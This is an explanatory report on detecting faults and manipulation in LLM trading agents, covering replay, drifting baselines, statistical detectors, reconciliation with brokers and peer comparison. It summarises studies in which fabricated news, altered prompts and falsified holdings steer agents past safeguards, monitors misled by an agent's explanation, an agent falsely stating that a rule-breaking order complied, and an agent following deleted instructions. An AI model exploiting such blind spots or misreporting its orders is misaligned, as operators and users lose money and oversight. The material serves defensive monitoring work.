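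When an operator replays a live agent, the agent's tools should return the results stored on the original day instead of fresh ones. If the agent words a search differently, the log may hold no matching result. The operator can then discard the run or supply a new result, but either way the replay does not exactly repeat the original situation.

Replay also cannot detect when every record is missing the same piece. Khatchadourian took the logs of 48 runs with perfect agreement and deleted the first tool call from each. The shortened logs still agreed perfectly. Only a comparison with a separate record of completed calls exposed the deletion in every run.

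Cost limits how widely an operator can use replay. Rerunning each of the 7.5 million turns in DX Terminal Pro 20 times would have taken 150 million extra model runs. It makes more sense to replay only the few decisions that a cheaper detector has already flagged.

### When the news is false

Replay can't show that the Nvidia headline was false, however many times the operator runs it. The recorded inputs include the headline, so the agent reads it again and buys again. The match rate of 18 in 20 makes the order look normal, and it was normal in the sense that this agent usually buys after an upgrade. Removing the headline shows that the order depended on it, but removing a headline about a genuine upgrade would give the same result. Comparing the order with the agent's responses to similar news has the same weakness, because the agent reacts to a convincing false story much as it reacts to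 a true one.

Experiments suggest that agents are easy to mislead in this way. In *Adversarial News*, which Ren and colleagues summarise, altered headlines on a single day cut annual returns by 3.67 percentage points on average and by up to 17.70 points. In *AutoRedTrader*, which their survey also covers, 69% of fake news items reached the agent's decision and 26.7% changed the trade. More than half of the items that reached the decision therefore left the trade unchanged, and a detector that examined only trades would have missed them.

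Financial results are not a reliable warning of manipulation either. *TradeTrap* (2025) reports that one type of agent had stable returns while fabricated news was driving its decisions. Ren and colleagues describe a separate attack on teams of trading agents in which successful attempts caused a median loss of zero.

*Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) tested fabricated news on more than 10,000 simulated trading decisions involving 15 stocks, and the attacks succeeded 62% of the time on average. The study concludes that no filter based on content alone can separate fabricated news from real news, and that a defence has to verify a story's source.

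A detector can treat the source of each story as part of the context. It could record whether a second feed carried the story and how long that took. An agent that has placed large orders on single-source news only twice in six months would stand out when it did so again on Day 3. The method would also flag some genuine news, because true stories often appear in one place first, but it would direct a reviewer's attention to the headline rather than the order.

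### Separating changes in the market from changes in the agent

A baseline can go out of date even if nobody tampers with the inputs. The Amazon Web Services guidance *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* distinguishes data drift, a change in what the agent reads, from concept drift, a change in how its outputs relate to its inputs. It warns that teams that confuse the two may fix the wrong thing.

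For a trading agent, data drift often comes from a change in market regime, such as a shift from calm trading to high volatility. Turnover may double because major news arrives twice as often, even though the agent reacts to each story as before. A baseline conditioned on news and volatility will account for much of the effect of such changes, at least until conditions differ from any in the log.

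Operators can cause sudden concept drift by editing a prompt or rearranging the agents. In *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, Han (2026) compared a single agent with a chain of ten, both running the same small model at temperature zero. Each setup repeated its own decisions perfectly, but the two agreed on only 16 of 32 financial cases. Operators can at least date such changes from their records and start a new baseline after each one.

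Memory can change an agent's behaviour more gradually. An agent with six months of notes about failed technology trades may respond to "NVDA upgraded" more cautiously than it did in its first week, even though its model and instructions are the same. A vendor's unannounced update to a hosted model can also cause concept drift.

Replaying stored inputs helps to distinguish a change in the market from a change in the agent, because the inputs stay the same. If live turnover has doubled but the agent still makes the same decisions on last quarter's inputs, the market is the more likely cause. If its decisions on those inputs have changed, something in the agent has changed. To test for the effect of memory, the operator can run the same headline twice, once with the current memory and once with a copy saved months earlier, keeping everything else the same.

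### Testing whether a hosted model has changed

An operator can use the same idea to check on a vendor regularly. The operator keeps a fixed set of test decisions, runs each one repeatedly when the baseline is new, and runs them again every week or month. A difference in the answers that is larger than the agent's ordinary variation suggests that the model has changed.

Han provides some evidence of what such a check might find. He ran 32 fixed cases, covering credit, trading, money laundering and portfolio decisions, on four Claude Opus releases over 185 days. Each release answered each case three times, and Han took the most common answer. The second release matched the first on every case. Agreement with the original decisions then fell to 29 of 32 cases (90.6%). Every changed answer was more cautious than the original, for example "hold" instead of "buy".

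The three changed cases are unlikely to be due to chance, because when Han ran one hosted Opus model 960 times on the same set without changing the version, only one answer departed from the usual one. The cases that changed in the third release were also different from those that changed in the fourth, so individual answers kept changing even though the overall rate stayed steady. Han chose to compare dated releases, so the experiment does not show how often vendors make silent changes or how large those changes are.

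Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing small counts, can help detect a change in the agent's choices. Suppose the agent chose "buy" in 18 of 20 runs of one test decision in March and in 11 of 20 runs in June. If its behaviour had not changed, a difference at least this unlikely would occur about 3% of the time. That is moderate evidence of a change for a single decision, but with 100 test decisions, up to about three would reach that level by chance.

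A permutation test can avoid this problem by testing all the decisions together. The operator adds up the differences between March and June for every test decision. Software then shuffles the dates among each decision's runs thousands of times, recalculating the total after each shuffle. If the model has not changed, the dates are interchangeable, and the real total should be similar to the shuffled ones. If only 1% of the shuffles produce a total as large as the real one, a change is likely.

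Detecting small changes requires many runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 80% in how often the agent buys, an operator would need about 200 runs of that decision in each period. Including borderline decisions in the set helps, since a slight change in the model can reverse a close call without affecting an obvious one. A positive result shows only that answers have changed. The cause could be new model weights or another change on the vendor's side, such as different software for running the model.

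The operator also needs to keep the settings constant, and vendors do not always allow this. Han found that Claude Opus 5 rejects requests that set the temperature to zero, so an operator whose baseline used that setting could not reproduce it on the newer model. Running a model on the operator's own machines avoids the problem. In Han's tests, a small local model gave its usual answer in all 320 runs, and a hosted Claude Haiku model, fixed to a dated release and set to temperature zero, did so in 319.

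### How often to update the baseline

AWS recommends building a baseline from two to four weeks of data, then updating it on a rolling basis. It suggests weekly windows for agents that developers are still changing and monthly or longer ones for stable agents. AWS warns that a baseline frozen at deployment "will eventually flag every day as anomalous". It reports no measurements to support these intervals.

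They may suit an agent that handles similar requests every day better than one that trades on news. Four weeks contain about 20 trading days, and perhaps only a few of those bring major news. Some events are much rarer. A company usually reports earnings once a quarter, so collecting five reports from the same company takes a year. The four Opus releases in Han's study were on average about two months apart. An operator who adopted each new release would have changed models several times before collecting five comparable days.

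Frequent updates also make it easier for a fault to become part of the baseline. Suppose a flaw in the agent's memory raises its ordinary turnover by one percentage point a week, starting from 10%. A baseline that averages the previous four weeks rises too, staying 2.5 points behind. With a standard deviation of about 4 points, the score never gets much above 0.6, even after 20 weeks, when turnover has reached 30%. Against a baseline frozen at the start, the score would reach 3 in week 12. Methods such as CUSUM, which add up small deviations, can find gradual shifts sooner, but they also need a baseline that does not move with the fault.

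One solution is to keep both a rolling baseline and a fixed one. The rolling baseline helps detect sudden departures from recent behaviour. The fixed baseline, drawn from a period that a person has reviewed, shows how far the agent has moved in total. When the two diverge, replaying stored inputs can help show whether the market or the agent has changed, and the reviewer can then decide whether to accept the new pattern as normal.

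The operator must also decide whether to add flagged days to the baseline. Adding them straight away makes the detector treat the behaviour it has just flagged as normal. Leaving them all out limits the baseline to the quietest behaviour, which shrinks its spread and makes more ordinary days look unusual. It is safer to hold flagged days back until someone has reviewed them. A day of heavy trading after real news would then enter the baseline, while Day 3 of the Nvidia example, if flagged, would stay out once the reviewer found that the headline was false.

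## Detecting unusual trades and positions in one agent's log

Once an operator has a baseline, departures from it are easiest to look for in the agent's orders and positions. These are numbers, so a detector can score them without a language model, and a broker can confirm most of them.

### Features and the faults they reveal

A feature is a number that a detector calculates from the log. The table lists seven that suit a trading agent.

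| Feature | Calculation | Faults it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Order size | Value of the order as a share of the portfolio | A misplaced decimal point, or dollars confused with shares |
| Leverage | Value of all positions divided by the account's own money | Exposure that builds up because the agent has lost track of its holdings |
| Turnover | Value traded in a day as a share of the portfolio | A loop of repeated trades or, if low, a dead news feed |
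| Concentration | Largest position as a share of the portfolio | A false story or altered instruction that outweighs everything else |
| Holding time | Time from opening a position to closing it | Pointless buying and selling, or a forgotten position |
| Cancellations | Share of orders withdrawn before they fill | Software that keeps resubmitting an order, or spoofing (placing large orders and cancelling them to mislead other traders) |
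| Distance from mandate | Room left before the nearest limit | An instruction the agent ignores, or a limit it treats as a target |

In the Nvidia example, the Day 5 order would have taken the agent exactly to its share limit, reducing the distance from mandate to zero. One such order means little, but if the agent's positions repeatedly ended up exactly at their limits, a reviewer might want to know why.

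### Scoring one feature at a time

The simplest detector calculates a standardised residual, z = (actual − expected) / spread, like the turnover scores for the day of major news.

Undetected mistakes in the baseline can inflate the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. Suppose an agent's last ten orders were for 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6 and 40% of its portfolio, and nobody noticed that the 40% order was a mistake. The average is 7.6% and the standard deviation is 11.4 percentage points, so a second mistaken order, for 20%, is only 1.1 standard deviations above the average.

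The median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the values from their median, is more robust. Here the median is 4% and the median absolute deviation is 1 percentage point. Multiplying the deviation by 1.48 makes it comparable to a standard deviation for data that follow a bell curve. The 20% order is 16 points above the median, so its score is 16 / 1.48, or about 11.

### Unusual combinations

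Scoring each feature separately misses cases where every value is ordinary but the combination is not. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a set of features lies from its average, allowing for how the features normally vary together:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the list of today's values, μ is the list of averages, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each feature and the covariance of each pair. For two features with standardised values z₁ and z₂ and correlation r, the formula becomes:

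D² = (z₁² − 2r z₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − r²)

Suppose an agent places an average of 20 orders a day, with a standard deviation of 4, and its turnover averages 10%, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. Order count and turnover have a correlation of 0.8. The table compares two days on which the agent places 26 orders.

| Day | z for orders | z for turnover | D² | Share of normal days at least this unusual |
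|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 orders, 16% turnover | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 29% |
| 26 orders, 4% turnover | 1.5 | −1.5 | 22.5 | About 1 in 77,000 |

A score of 1.5 in either direction is unremarkable, because a bell curve produces one at least that large on about one day in seven. But placing 26 orders with a turnover of 4% means the agent traded in much smaller pieces than usual. It might be stuck in a loop of tiny orders, or its user might have asked it to split its trades.

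The method needs plenty of data because, with all seven features, the covariance matrix has 28 separate numbers to estimate. It also assumes that normal days form a single cloud around the average. If an agent trades almost nothing on half its days and about 30% of its portfolio on the rest, its average turnover is about 15%. A day of 15% turnover would then count as normal by Mahalanobis distance, even if the agent had never had one.

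An isolation forest does not make this assumption. *Isolation Forest* (Liu, Ting and Zhou, 2008) proposed isolating anomalies directly instead of first building a profile of normal data. The algorithm takes a random sample of past days, picks a feature at random and splits the sample at a random value of that feature. It keeps splitting each part in this way until every day is alone or the tree reaches a height limit, then repeats the process to build many more trees. An unusual day is usually alone after a few splits. The day with 15% turnover would usually need two or three, because it sits in a wide gap between the two groups.

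The anomaly score is 2^(−h/c), where h is the average number of splits needed to isolate the day and c is the average expected for the sample size. For a sample of 256 days, c is about 10.2. A day that takes 4 splits scores 0.76, and one that takes 12 scores 0.44. Scores well above 0.5 suggest an anomaly.

Standard isolation trees split on one feature at a time, so they are slower to isolate the day with 26 orders and 4% turnover. Adding average order size as a feature would help, since it fell from about 0.5% of the portfolio to 0.15%. Repeated faults are also harder to isolate. *Isolation-Based Anomaly Detection* (2012), a later paper by the same three researchers, describes anomalies as "few and different", but an agent that repeats a mistake every hour soon produces a large group of similar points.

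### Small shifts that last

A detector that scores each day separately can miss a small change that persists. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up the daily scores:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + z_t − k)

The sum starts at zero, and the detector raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a threshold. Each day the detector subtracts an allowance, k, so that ordinary variation does not accumulate. An online textbook chapter, *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, recommends setting k to half the shift that the operator wants to catch quickly. This sum detects increases, and a second sum with the sign of z reversed detects decreases.

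Suppose k is 0.5, the threshold is 5, and an agent's turnover rises by one standard deviation and stays there. If z is exactly 1 every day, the sum grows by 0.5 a day. It equals the threshold on day 10 and first exceeds it on day 11, when it reaches 5.5.

Real scores vary from day to day, so the delay also varies. JMP, a maker of statistical software, gives average delays for these settings and for a plain control chart. A plain control chart flags any single value more than three standard deviations from the average. The table treats each sample as one day.

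| Lasting shift, in standard deviations | Days to an alarm, plain chart | Days to an alarm, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarms) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

CUSUM detects small shifts much faster than the plain chart but is slightly slower for large ones, so it makes sense to run both. In the earlier example of a memory flaw that raised turnover by one percentage point a week, the score against a frozen baseline reached 3 in week 12. Ignoring random variation, a daily CUSUM would raise an alarm in week 5.

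One false alarm in 465 trading days is less than one a year for a single agent. But an operator running one CUSUM for each of 150,000 agents would get about 320 false alarms a day.

These figures also assume that the scores are independent and that the baseline is accurate. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) notes that classical methods often set their thresholds by assuming a known or simple distribution before the change, which is impractical for the text that generative AI reads and writes. Order sizes and turnover are easier to model than text, but busy trading days tend to come in runs, so the scores may not be independent. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests looking for a change in the distribution given what came before. For a trading agent, this means running CUSUM on the residuals from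 a baseline that accounts for news.

Choosing between a fixed and a rolling baseline remains difficult. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) reports simulations of groups of agents in which fixed baselines flagged legitimate learning, while adaptive ones missed agents that turned harmful slowly enough. Helm et al. conjecture that every monitor faces this trade-off.

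The best evidence on how these detectors work on LLM agents comes from tasks other than trading. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, collected 2,823 runs and recorded each step's output, tool use and timing. One detector used a small network to predict the next step and CUSUM to accumulate its errors. Another calculated the Mahalanobis distance of each step separately. In runs with at least nine steps left after a fault began, the CUSUM detector's detection rate was 40 percentage points higher than the Mahalanobis detector's. With three steps or fewer left, it was only 9 points higher. Some of the advantage may come from the network rather than from CUSUM, but one would expect CUSUM to do better when it has more steps over which to accumulate errors.

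Dubey also found that a detector calibrated on one model did not work on another. On the new model, the chance that a failed run would score higher than a healthy one was 53%, barely better than a coin toss. Recalibrating the detector on the new model's healthy runs raised this to 89%.

### Learning what the agent would normally do next

The detectors above score summaries of behaviour, whereas *OIL-AD* (Offline Imitation Learning based Anomaly Detection; Wang, Erfani and colleagues, 2024) scores a sequence of decisions directly. It trains a network on normal sequences to predict the next action in each situation. The network gives each possible action a number, then converts these numbers to probabilities. OIL-AD treats the numbers as the actions' values. For example, at one decision, a trading agent's possible actions might have learned values of 2 for buying, 1.5 for holding and −3 for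 selling, which correspond to probabilities of about 62%, 38% and 0.4%. Holding would be a slight departure from the usual choice, and selling a large one.

OIL-AD computes two scores. The first, action optimality, adds up the gaps between the value of each action taken and the highest value available at that decision, over a window of decisions. The second, sequential association, measures whether the agent seems to be making progress. OIL-AD averages the action values in each situation, weighted by the actions' probabilities, and trains the network so that this average tends to rise during a normal sequence. The sequential association score is the rank correlation between that average and time, which is 1 if the average always rises. An isolation forest then draws a boundary around the pairs of scores from normal sequences.

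The method does not require the agent's true rewards, so "optimal" means similar to the behaviour in the normal sequences. An agent that was habitually reckless during training would therefore still score well if it remained reckless.

Wang, Erfani and colleagues tested OIL-AD on taxi routes in Chengdu, ship routes near Australia and a simulated lunar lander, with artificial anomalies such as detours and random actions. They measured performance with F1, which is high only when precision and recall are both high. OIL-AD scored 98% to 99.8% on the lander, about 80% on the taxis and 40% to 46% on the ships. Using OIL-AD's two scores instead of ordinary taxi data raised an isolation forest's F1 on detours from 35% to 80%.

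OIL-AD dates from February 2024, before LLM agents traded real money on any scale, and no published study appears to have applied it to them. It would need changes to work on trades, because it handles only a fixed set of actions, such as buy, sell and hold. The paper leaves continuous quantities, such as order size, to future work. The idea of steady progress also fits a taxi better than a portfolio, which has no destination. Trading probably resembles the ship data most, because the ships had many destinations and few constraints on their routes.

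### How tampering changes an agent's trades

*TradeTrap*, a December 2025 study that corrupted trading agents one component at a time, gives some idea of which features would respond to a fault. It divides an agent into market intelligence, strategy formulation, portfolio and ledger handling, and trade execution, and reports attacks on the first three. These attacks include false news, falsified tool results, altered prompts, fabricated entries in the trade history and false readings of current holdings.

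The agents started with $5,000 and traded about 100 Nasdaq stocks at historical prices for one month, without fees. An "adaptive" agent chose its own tools and steps, while a "procedural" agent followed a fixed sequence. The table compares normal and attacked runs. Drawdown is the largest fall in the portfolio's value from a peak.

| Attack and agent | Largest position, % of portfolio | Maximum drawdown | Total return |
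|---|---|---|---|
| False news, adaptive | 79.7 → 77.1 | 4.7% → 4.9% | 11.6% → 5.3% |
| Altered prompt, adaptive | 39.2 → 99.98 | 2.3% → 8.1% | 7.8% → 0.9% |
| Fabricated trade history, adaptive | 39.2 → 42.7 | 2.3% → 3.4% | 7.8% → 1.9% |
| False holdings, adaptive | 39.2 → 63.1 | 2.3% → 3.1% | 7.8% → 9.8% |
| False holdings, procedural | 19.2 → 100 | 1.6% → 92.0% | 0.9% → −61.0% |

The altered prompt would have been easy to detect because the number of trades rose from 47 to 391 and, at one point, almost the whole portfolio was in one stock. Concentration and drawdown were nearly the same with false news as with genuine news, and the fabricated trade history also had only a small effect on them, so these two features would have been little help in detecting either.

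False data about holdings had opposite effects on the two agents. The adaptive agent's readings always showed that it held none of a particular stock, so it kept buying more. The stock rose, and the agent earned more than in the normal run. An alarm based on losses would not have gone off, even though the agent took on much more risk.

The procedural agent's readings always showed that it held some of the stock, so it kept selling. After it had sold all its real shares, it sold borrowed ones (short selling) and lost heavily as the price rose. Its average exposure grew from 21% of its capital to 647%. A leverage feature calculated from its true positions would have flagged this increase.

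*TradeTrap* concludes that small distortions can cause large losses "without triggering conventional safeguards". The procedural agent probably triggered none because its risk rules used the same false holdings as its trading decisions. Each sale appeared to reduce a position but actually enlarged a short one. The study's nine metrics do not count alarms, so it does not show how a separate detector would have performed. A real broker's margin rules, which limit how much a client can trade with borrowed money or shares, would probably have stopped the procedural agent much earlier.

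### Comparing the agent's holdings with the broker's

Reconciliation could have caught the false holdings before leverage became unusual. A trading firm compares its own records with its broker's every day, and EU rules require this for algorithmic trading. The firm matches cash, holdings and individual trades. Some differences are due to timing, such as when an order fills after one side has closed its books. The firm investigates any others.

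Suppose an agent holds 100 shares, but its corrupted ledger always shows 100, however many it sells. On the first day it sells all 100, an ordinary trade that the detectors described above would have little reason to flag. That evening the broker's records show zero shares, while the agent's ledger still shows 100. If nobody acts, the agent sells another 100 the next day, and the difference between the two records grows to 200.

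The log needs to include the holdings shown to the agent in each prompt, so that these can be compared with the broker's record. In *TradeTrap*, the attack changed only the figures that the agent read, while a separate record of its true positions stayed correct. Comparing that separate record with the broker's would have shown no difference.

Reconciliation can also catch an agent's own mistakes about its holdings. In another *TradeTrap* test, the attackers fed an agent false prices showing a crash and a rebound. The agent bought nine Apple shares, sold them the next day, and on the third day reasoned as if it still had them. Comparing the holdings in its reasoning with the broker's record would have revealed the error.

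The firm can detect fabricated trade history by checking each trade against the broker's records, which will not include the invented trades. Reconciliation cannot detect false news or an altered prompt, because the agent's holdings are correct in those cases.

According to Ren and colleagues, none of the studies they reviewed deliberately corrupted an agent's book to test whether reconciliation would find the fault. The closest evidence is again from Dubey, who used ordinary software to recalculate agents' reported totals from the tool results the agents had received. This check caught 60% of failures with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, while the statistical detector caught 54% and raised false alarms on 17% of healthy runs. An exact check also has the advantage of needing no baseline.

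Daily reconciliation may be too slow for some agents. The agents in DX Terminal Pro took about 300 turns a day in a market that never closed. If a broker or blockchain provides current balances, software can compare them with the agent's holdings before every order.

### A small trained detector against LLM monitors

An operator that knows which kinds of misconduct to look for can train a detector on labelled examples. *ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with LLM monitors on synthetic records of market manipulation. Each of the 900 test cases marked one order and showed up to four orders on either side. In half of the cases, the marked order belonged to one of five schemes: spoofing, wash trading (trading with oneself to create false activity), pumping up a price before selling, churning (trading heavily for no economic reason) and placing large trades near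 the close of a period.

The trained detector used logistic regression, a simple method that weights each feature and converts the total into a probability. Its 17 features included order size, cancellations and how often the same trader switched between buying and selling. It learned from 900 other labelled cases. The LLM monitors received descriptions of the schemes but no examples. A third type of detector applied fixed rules.

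| Detector | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 89.2% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 70.9% | 59.5% | 91.7% |
| Claude Fable | 70.0% | 75.1% | 75.3% |
| Fixed rules | 70.0% | 79.7% | 72.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62.4% | 61.6% | 76.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.6% | 62.6% | 70.9% |

Giving the LLM monitors the same 17 features did not reliably help, and Claude Fable's F1 fell by 3.5 points.

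The monitors' performance depended partly on account names that hinted at each trader's role. Replacing those names with neutral ones, without changing any trades, lowered F1 by 8.0 points for GPT-6 Astra, 10.1 for Kimi K3, 13.5 for Claude Fable and 18.1 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. A firm that tests an LLM monitor should remove such clues first, because real accounts seldom have them.

The comparison favours logistic regression because it trained on labelled cases generated from the same templates as the test data. The result therefore does not show that it would detect a new form of manipulation. Its precision would also be much lower in real use, where far fewer than half of orders are manipulative. Even so, a small trained detector takes little compute to run and seems a sensible first choice for known patterns when good labels exist.

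In a second experiment, Luo and colleagues tested whether a trader's explanation could mislead a monitor. They used 256 orders that an LLM agent had written in a simulated market. Half of the orders had broken the market's rules or exceeded the account's resources. In one example, the agent noted that a price had risen 15.4%, beyond the 10% daily limit, then tried to sell at that price and stated that the order complied.

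Claude Fable wrongly accepted 8 of the 128 invalid orders when given the rules, the account's state and the order. It accepted 19 when it also saw the agent's explanation. An instruction to check the order against specific limits and balances reduced this to 2. The other monitors showed no clear effect from either change. The simulator had rejected all 128 orders using fixed checks on prices, cash and holdings, so an operator with the same information would not need a language model to catch them.

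## Comparing many agents to find unusual behaviour

An operator that runs many agents can also compare them with each other. This helps most on days of major news, when an agent's history has few comparable days but hundreds of other agents may be reacting to the same story.

### Judging an agent against its peers

A peer group is a set of agents that have the same settings and receive the same inputs at the same time. To score one agent, a detector subtracts the group's median behaviour from the agent's and divides by the group's spread. Subtracting the median removes the effect of any news that all the agents read, so the detector does not need an estimate of the news's importance or a similar past day for comparison.

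Suppose the agent whose turnover was 10% on a day of major news had 200 peers, with a median turnover of 31% and a median absolute deviation of 4 percentage points. Multiplying that deviation by 1.48 gives a spread of 5.9 points, so the agent scores (10 − 31) / 5.9, or about −3.6. It clearly reacted less than its peers. Its own history had only five comparable days, too few to show that its reaction was unusual.

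Agents should be compared with others that have similar settings, because settings can change behaviour a great deal. Users of DX Terminal Pro adjusted their agents with sliders numbered from 1 to 5. Barton and colleagues report that agents at the lowest trade-size setting spent about 2% of their available money on a purchase, while those at the highest spent about 95%. A purchase that used 90% of an agent's money would therefore be extreme at the lowest setting but ordinary at the highest.

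Even agents with identical settings and inputs often make different choices. In a later test, Barton and colleagues gave models 280 recorded market situations three times each and required them to trade. Claude Fable 5 changed the asset or the direction of its trade in 35% of the situations, and two Qwen 3.7 models did so in 90% to 95%. A single choice that differs from the group's is therefore weak evidence of a fault. Averages over many decisions, such as turnover or leverage, are safer to compare.

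### When the whole peer group is wrong

The subtraction removes shared mistakes along with shared news. If one failed feed served all 200 agents, they would all have low turnover and score close to zero. The false Nvidia headline would also go unnoticed if every peer had read it. This weakness is especially serious for LLM agents because so many run on the same few models.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, express the problem as a formula. They split each agent's trade into a part that pushes the price towards the asset's true value and a remainder. If the remainders have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ between agents, the variance of their average across N agents is:

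(1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ²

Only the first term shrinks as the group grows. With σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.5, the total is 0.505 for 100 agents and 0.5005 for 1,000. A peer-group detector subtracts the shared part of every agent's behaviour, so adding peers does not help reveal it.

Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and estimated that about half of a single model's variance was shared. The remaining variation was more strongly correlated among more capable models, while having the same vendor made no significant difference. The 21 pairs in this analysis came from only seven models, so the p-values overstate the strength of the evidence. Some of the correlation may also reflect sensible responses to the price trends and analysts' views included in the scenarios.

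In a simulated market, the same researchers showed every agent eight comments per round claiming that the displayed fair value was 25% to 30% too high and telling the agents to trade on a lower figure. The share of orders that moved the price towards its true value fell from 100% with neutral comments to 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. An agent that ignored the false comments and traded correctly would have stood out from its peers. However, the agents were partly following instructions, so the experiment is better evidence about shared inputs than about shared flaws in the models.

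*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) estimates how many independent opinions a large group of agents provides. If the agents' views have an average correlation of ρ, the effective number approaches 1/ρ as the group grows. One provider accounted for 80.5% of chatbot use in September 2026, and at that concentration the effective number is about 2.0. Spreading users evenly over very many providers would raise it only to 3.5. Both estimates assume that 40% of the variation in agents' views comes from each client's own circumstances.

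Using different models is therefore only a partial solution. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026), which describes a system with 21 portfolio-building agents, recommends mixing models and adding ordinary optimisation software that does not use a language model. The software is probably the more useful addition to a peer group, particularly if it reads a separate data feed, because it would not repeat the models' mistakes.

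### Two fleets of trading agents

Much of the evidence on comparing deployed trading agents comes from a September 2026 study by Barton and colleagues at DX Research Group, which covered two fleets. DX Terminal Pro had 3,505 agents, each managing a vault, an account that holds one user's money. DXAP had between 500 and 599 user-created agents, of which 91 to 117 were active at any one time. From June to August 2026, the DXAP agents took 231,638 turns, trading contracts that track an asset's price and never expire. Most had simulated accounts that started with $10,000.

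For DX Terminal Pro, the researchers used vault and request identifiers to link the records of each turn, then checked them against the blockchain. For DXAP, they matched each trade to the turn that produced it and to the prompt and settings used in that turn. Using current settings would have put many past trades in the wrong peer group, since users can change their settings at any time. The two fleets logged data in different formats, so the researchers compared summary measures, such as win rates and holding times, rather than merging individual records.

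Agents can also keep following old instructions. One DXAP agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under strategy text that its user had deleted, and it was still citing that text three weeks later. An operator can spot this by comparing the agent's stated reasons with the settings logged for the same turn.

Barton and colleagues conclude that settings and the software around the model determine behaviour more than strategy text does. Each step up DXAP's five-point risk slider raised leverage by 0.425, or 1.7 from the lowest setting to the highest. Differences between agents' average leverage explained 60% of the variance in leverage across trades. Those differences reflect everything stable about an agent, including its strategy text, so the 60% figure does not show that settings matter more than text.

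Other results suggest that a user's written strategy can strongly affect an agent's behaviour. When users named a level of leverage in their strategy, the agent's actual leverage followed it closely, with a rank correlation of 0.84. Strategy text also routinely overrode DXAP's trading-frequency slider. The slider had more control in DX Terminal Pro, where agents at the lowest activity setting traded on only 3.95% of turns even when users insisted on trading in their strategy text. Peer groups should probably match agents on specific written instructions as well as on sliders.

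The screen that agents read also shaped their choices. DXAP showed them the three assets whose prices had risen most, and they chose the third-ranked asset 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was not on the list. Every agent saw the same list, so this preference would look normal in a peer comparison.

### Leverage and liquidations

DXAP's median leverage stayed at five even though volatility in the highest of six bands was 5.7 times that in the lowest. The correlation between volatility and leverage was −0.001. Agents even took larger positions in volatile markets, with a median of $5,000 in the highest band and $3,500 in the lowest. Nearly all the agents shared this fault, so comparing them with each other would not reveal it.

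Liquidations were concentrated in a small part of the fleet. Agents that followed price trends and had the trading-frequency slider at its maximum accounted for 128 of the 205 liquidations (62%). These agents held about 11% of the book. If that means 11% of the 6,400 positions, about 18% of the group's positions ended in liquidation, compared with 1.4% of the rest. The group included 70 agents, so one or two unusually risky agents cannot explain the result.

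A peer group can therefore be too narrow. An agent in this group would have looked fairly ordinary beside others with the same settings, because nearly one in five of their positions also ended in liquidation. Comparing the groups reveals the problem. Trend-following agents with lower frequency settings opened 411 positions and had no liquidations, whereas the fleet's average rate would imply about 13. The exact rates are uncertain because there were only 205 liquidations in total, but the large difference remained when the researchers compared positions opened on the same day.

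### Checking an order after the agent writes it

Barton and colleagues also tested whether a language model could predict liquidations from the log. They gave each turn's record to a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, and trained a detector on the model's internal activity. The orders this detector flagged included 71 of the 205 liquidations. With the same 10% flagging budget, a detector that used 25 plain numerical features caught 57. The improvement was small and only just statistically significant at the 90% level.

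It also appeared only after the model had read the order. When the researchers stopped the model at three earlier points in the record, its activity added nothing to the plain features. This is probably because the risk of liquidation depends on the trade, and the same market and portfolio could lead to many different trades until the order appears. After the order, the model's activity revealed the chosen asset and direction almost perfectly, which suggests it mostly reflected the order itself.

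The evidence for a sudden change at the order is weak, because the difference between the last reading before it and the first reading after it was not significant. Liquidations were also partly predictable from an agent's strategy type and slider settings, which were known before it wrote any order. The model that read the records did not do the trading, so the test does not show whether the trading model recognised the risk. An operator could run such a check after the agent writes an order and before the exchange receives it.

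Asking agents to state how far the price could move before liquidation did not make them more careful. They were liquidated after 5.8% of the entries where they stated this distance and 1.2% of the entries where they didn't. A detector should not treat a stated risk calculation as a sign of caution.

### Reliability of the DX Research Group study

Simulated trading probably made DXAP look safer than it was. Orders filled at the current price without slippage, positions incurred no funding charges, and liquidation came about twice as late as it would have on the real exchange. The model qwen3.7-plus ran 86 of the 91 agents active on 22 July, so the results might not hold for other models.

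The paper comes from the laboratory that built both platforms, so its authors have a stake in the results, and it lists the post-order check among the laboratory's development plans. It does report unfavourable results, including a loss of $217,000 across DXAP, most of it simulated.

They also retracted three earlier findings. One supposed trading advantage came from a timestamp error. In each of the other two, they had claimed that one group of agents was the only profitable one, but they withdrew both claims after checking which days each group had traded. In peer comparison generally, a group may look skilful or reckless only because it traded on different days from the others. Even on the same day, small differences in timing matter. In one test, shifting an identical setup's schedule by 15 minutes changed its result from a loss of $88 to a gain of $21.

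### Waves of buying and selling

Peer comparison is used to find an agent that differs from the group. Finding a collective anomaly requires checking whether the whole group is behaving unusually. On 1 March 2026, for example, 1,544 of DX Terminal Pro's 3,454 active vaults (45%) bought a token called FEET within one hour, with purchases peaking at 441 a minute.

The agents did not communicate. Barton and colleagues explain that the agents all read the same market data, and that each purchase raised the trading volume and price momentum that other agents saw on their next turn. The shared model and prompt probably strengthened the effect, but the study did not isolate a cause.

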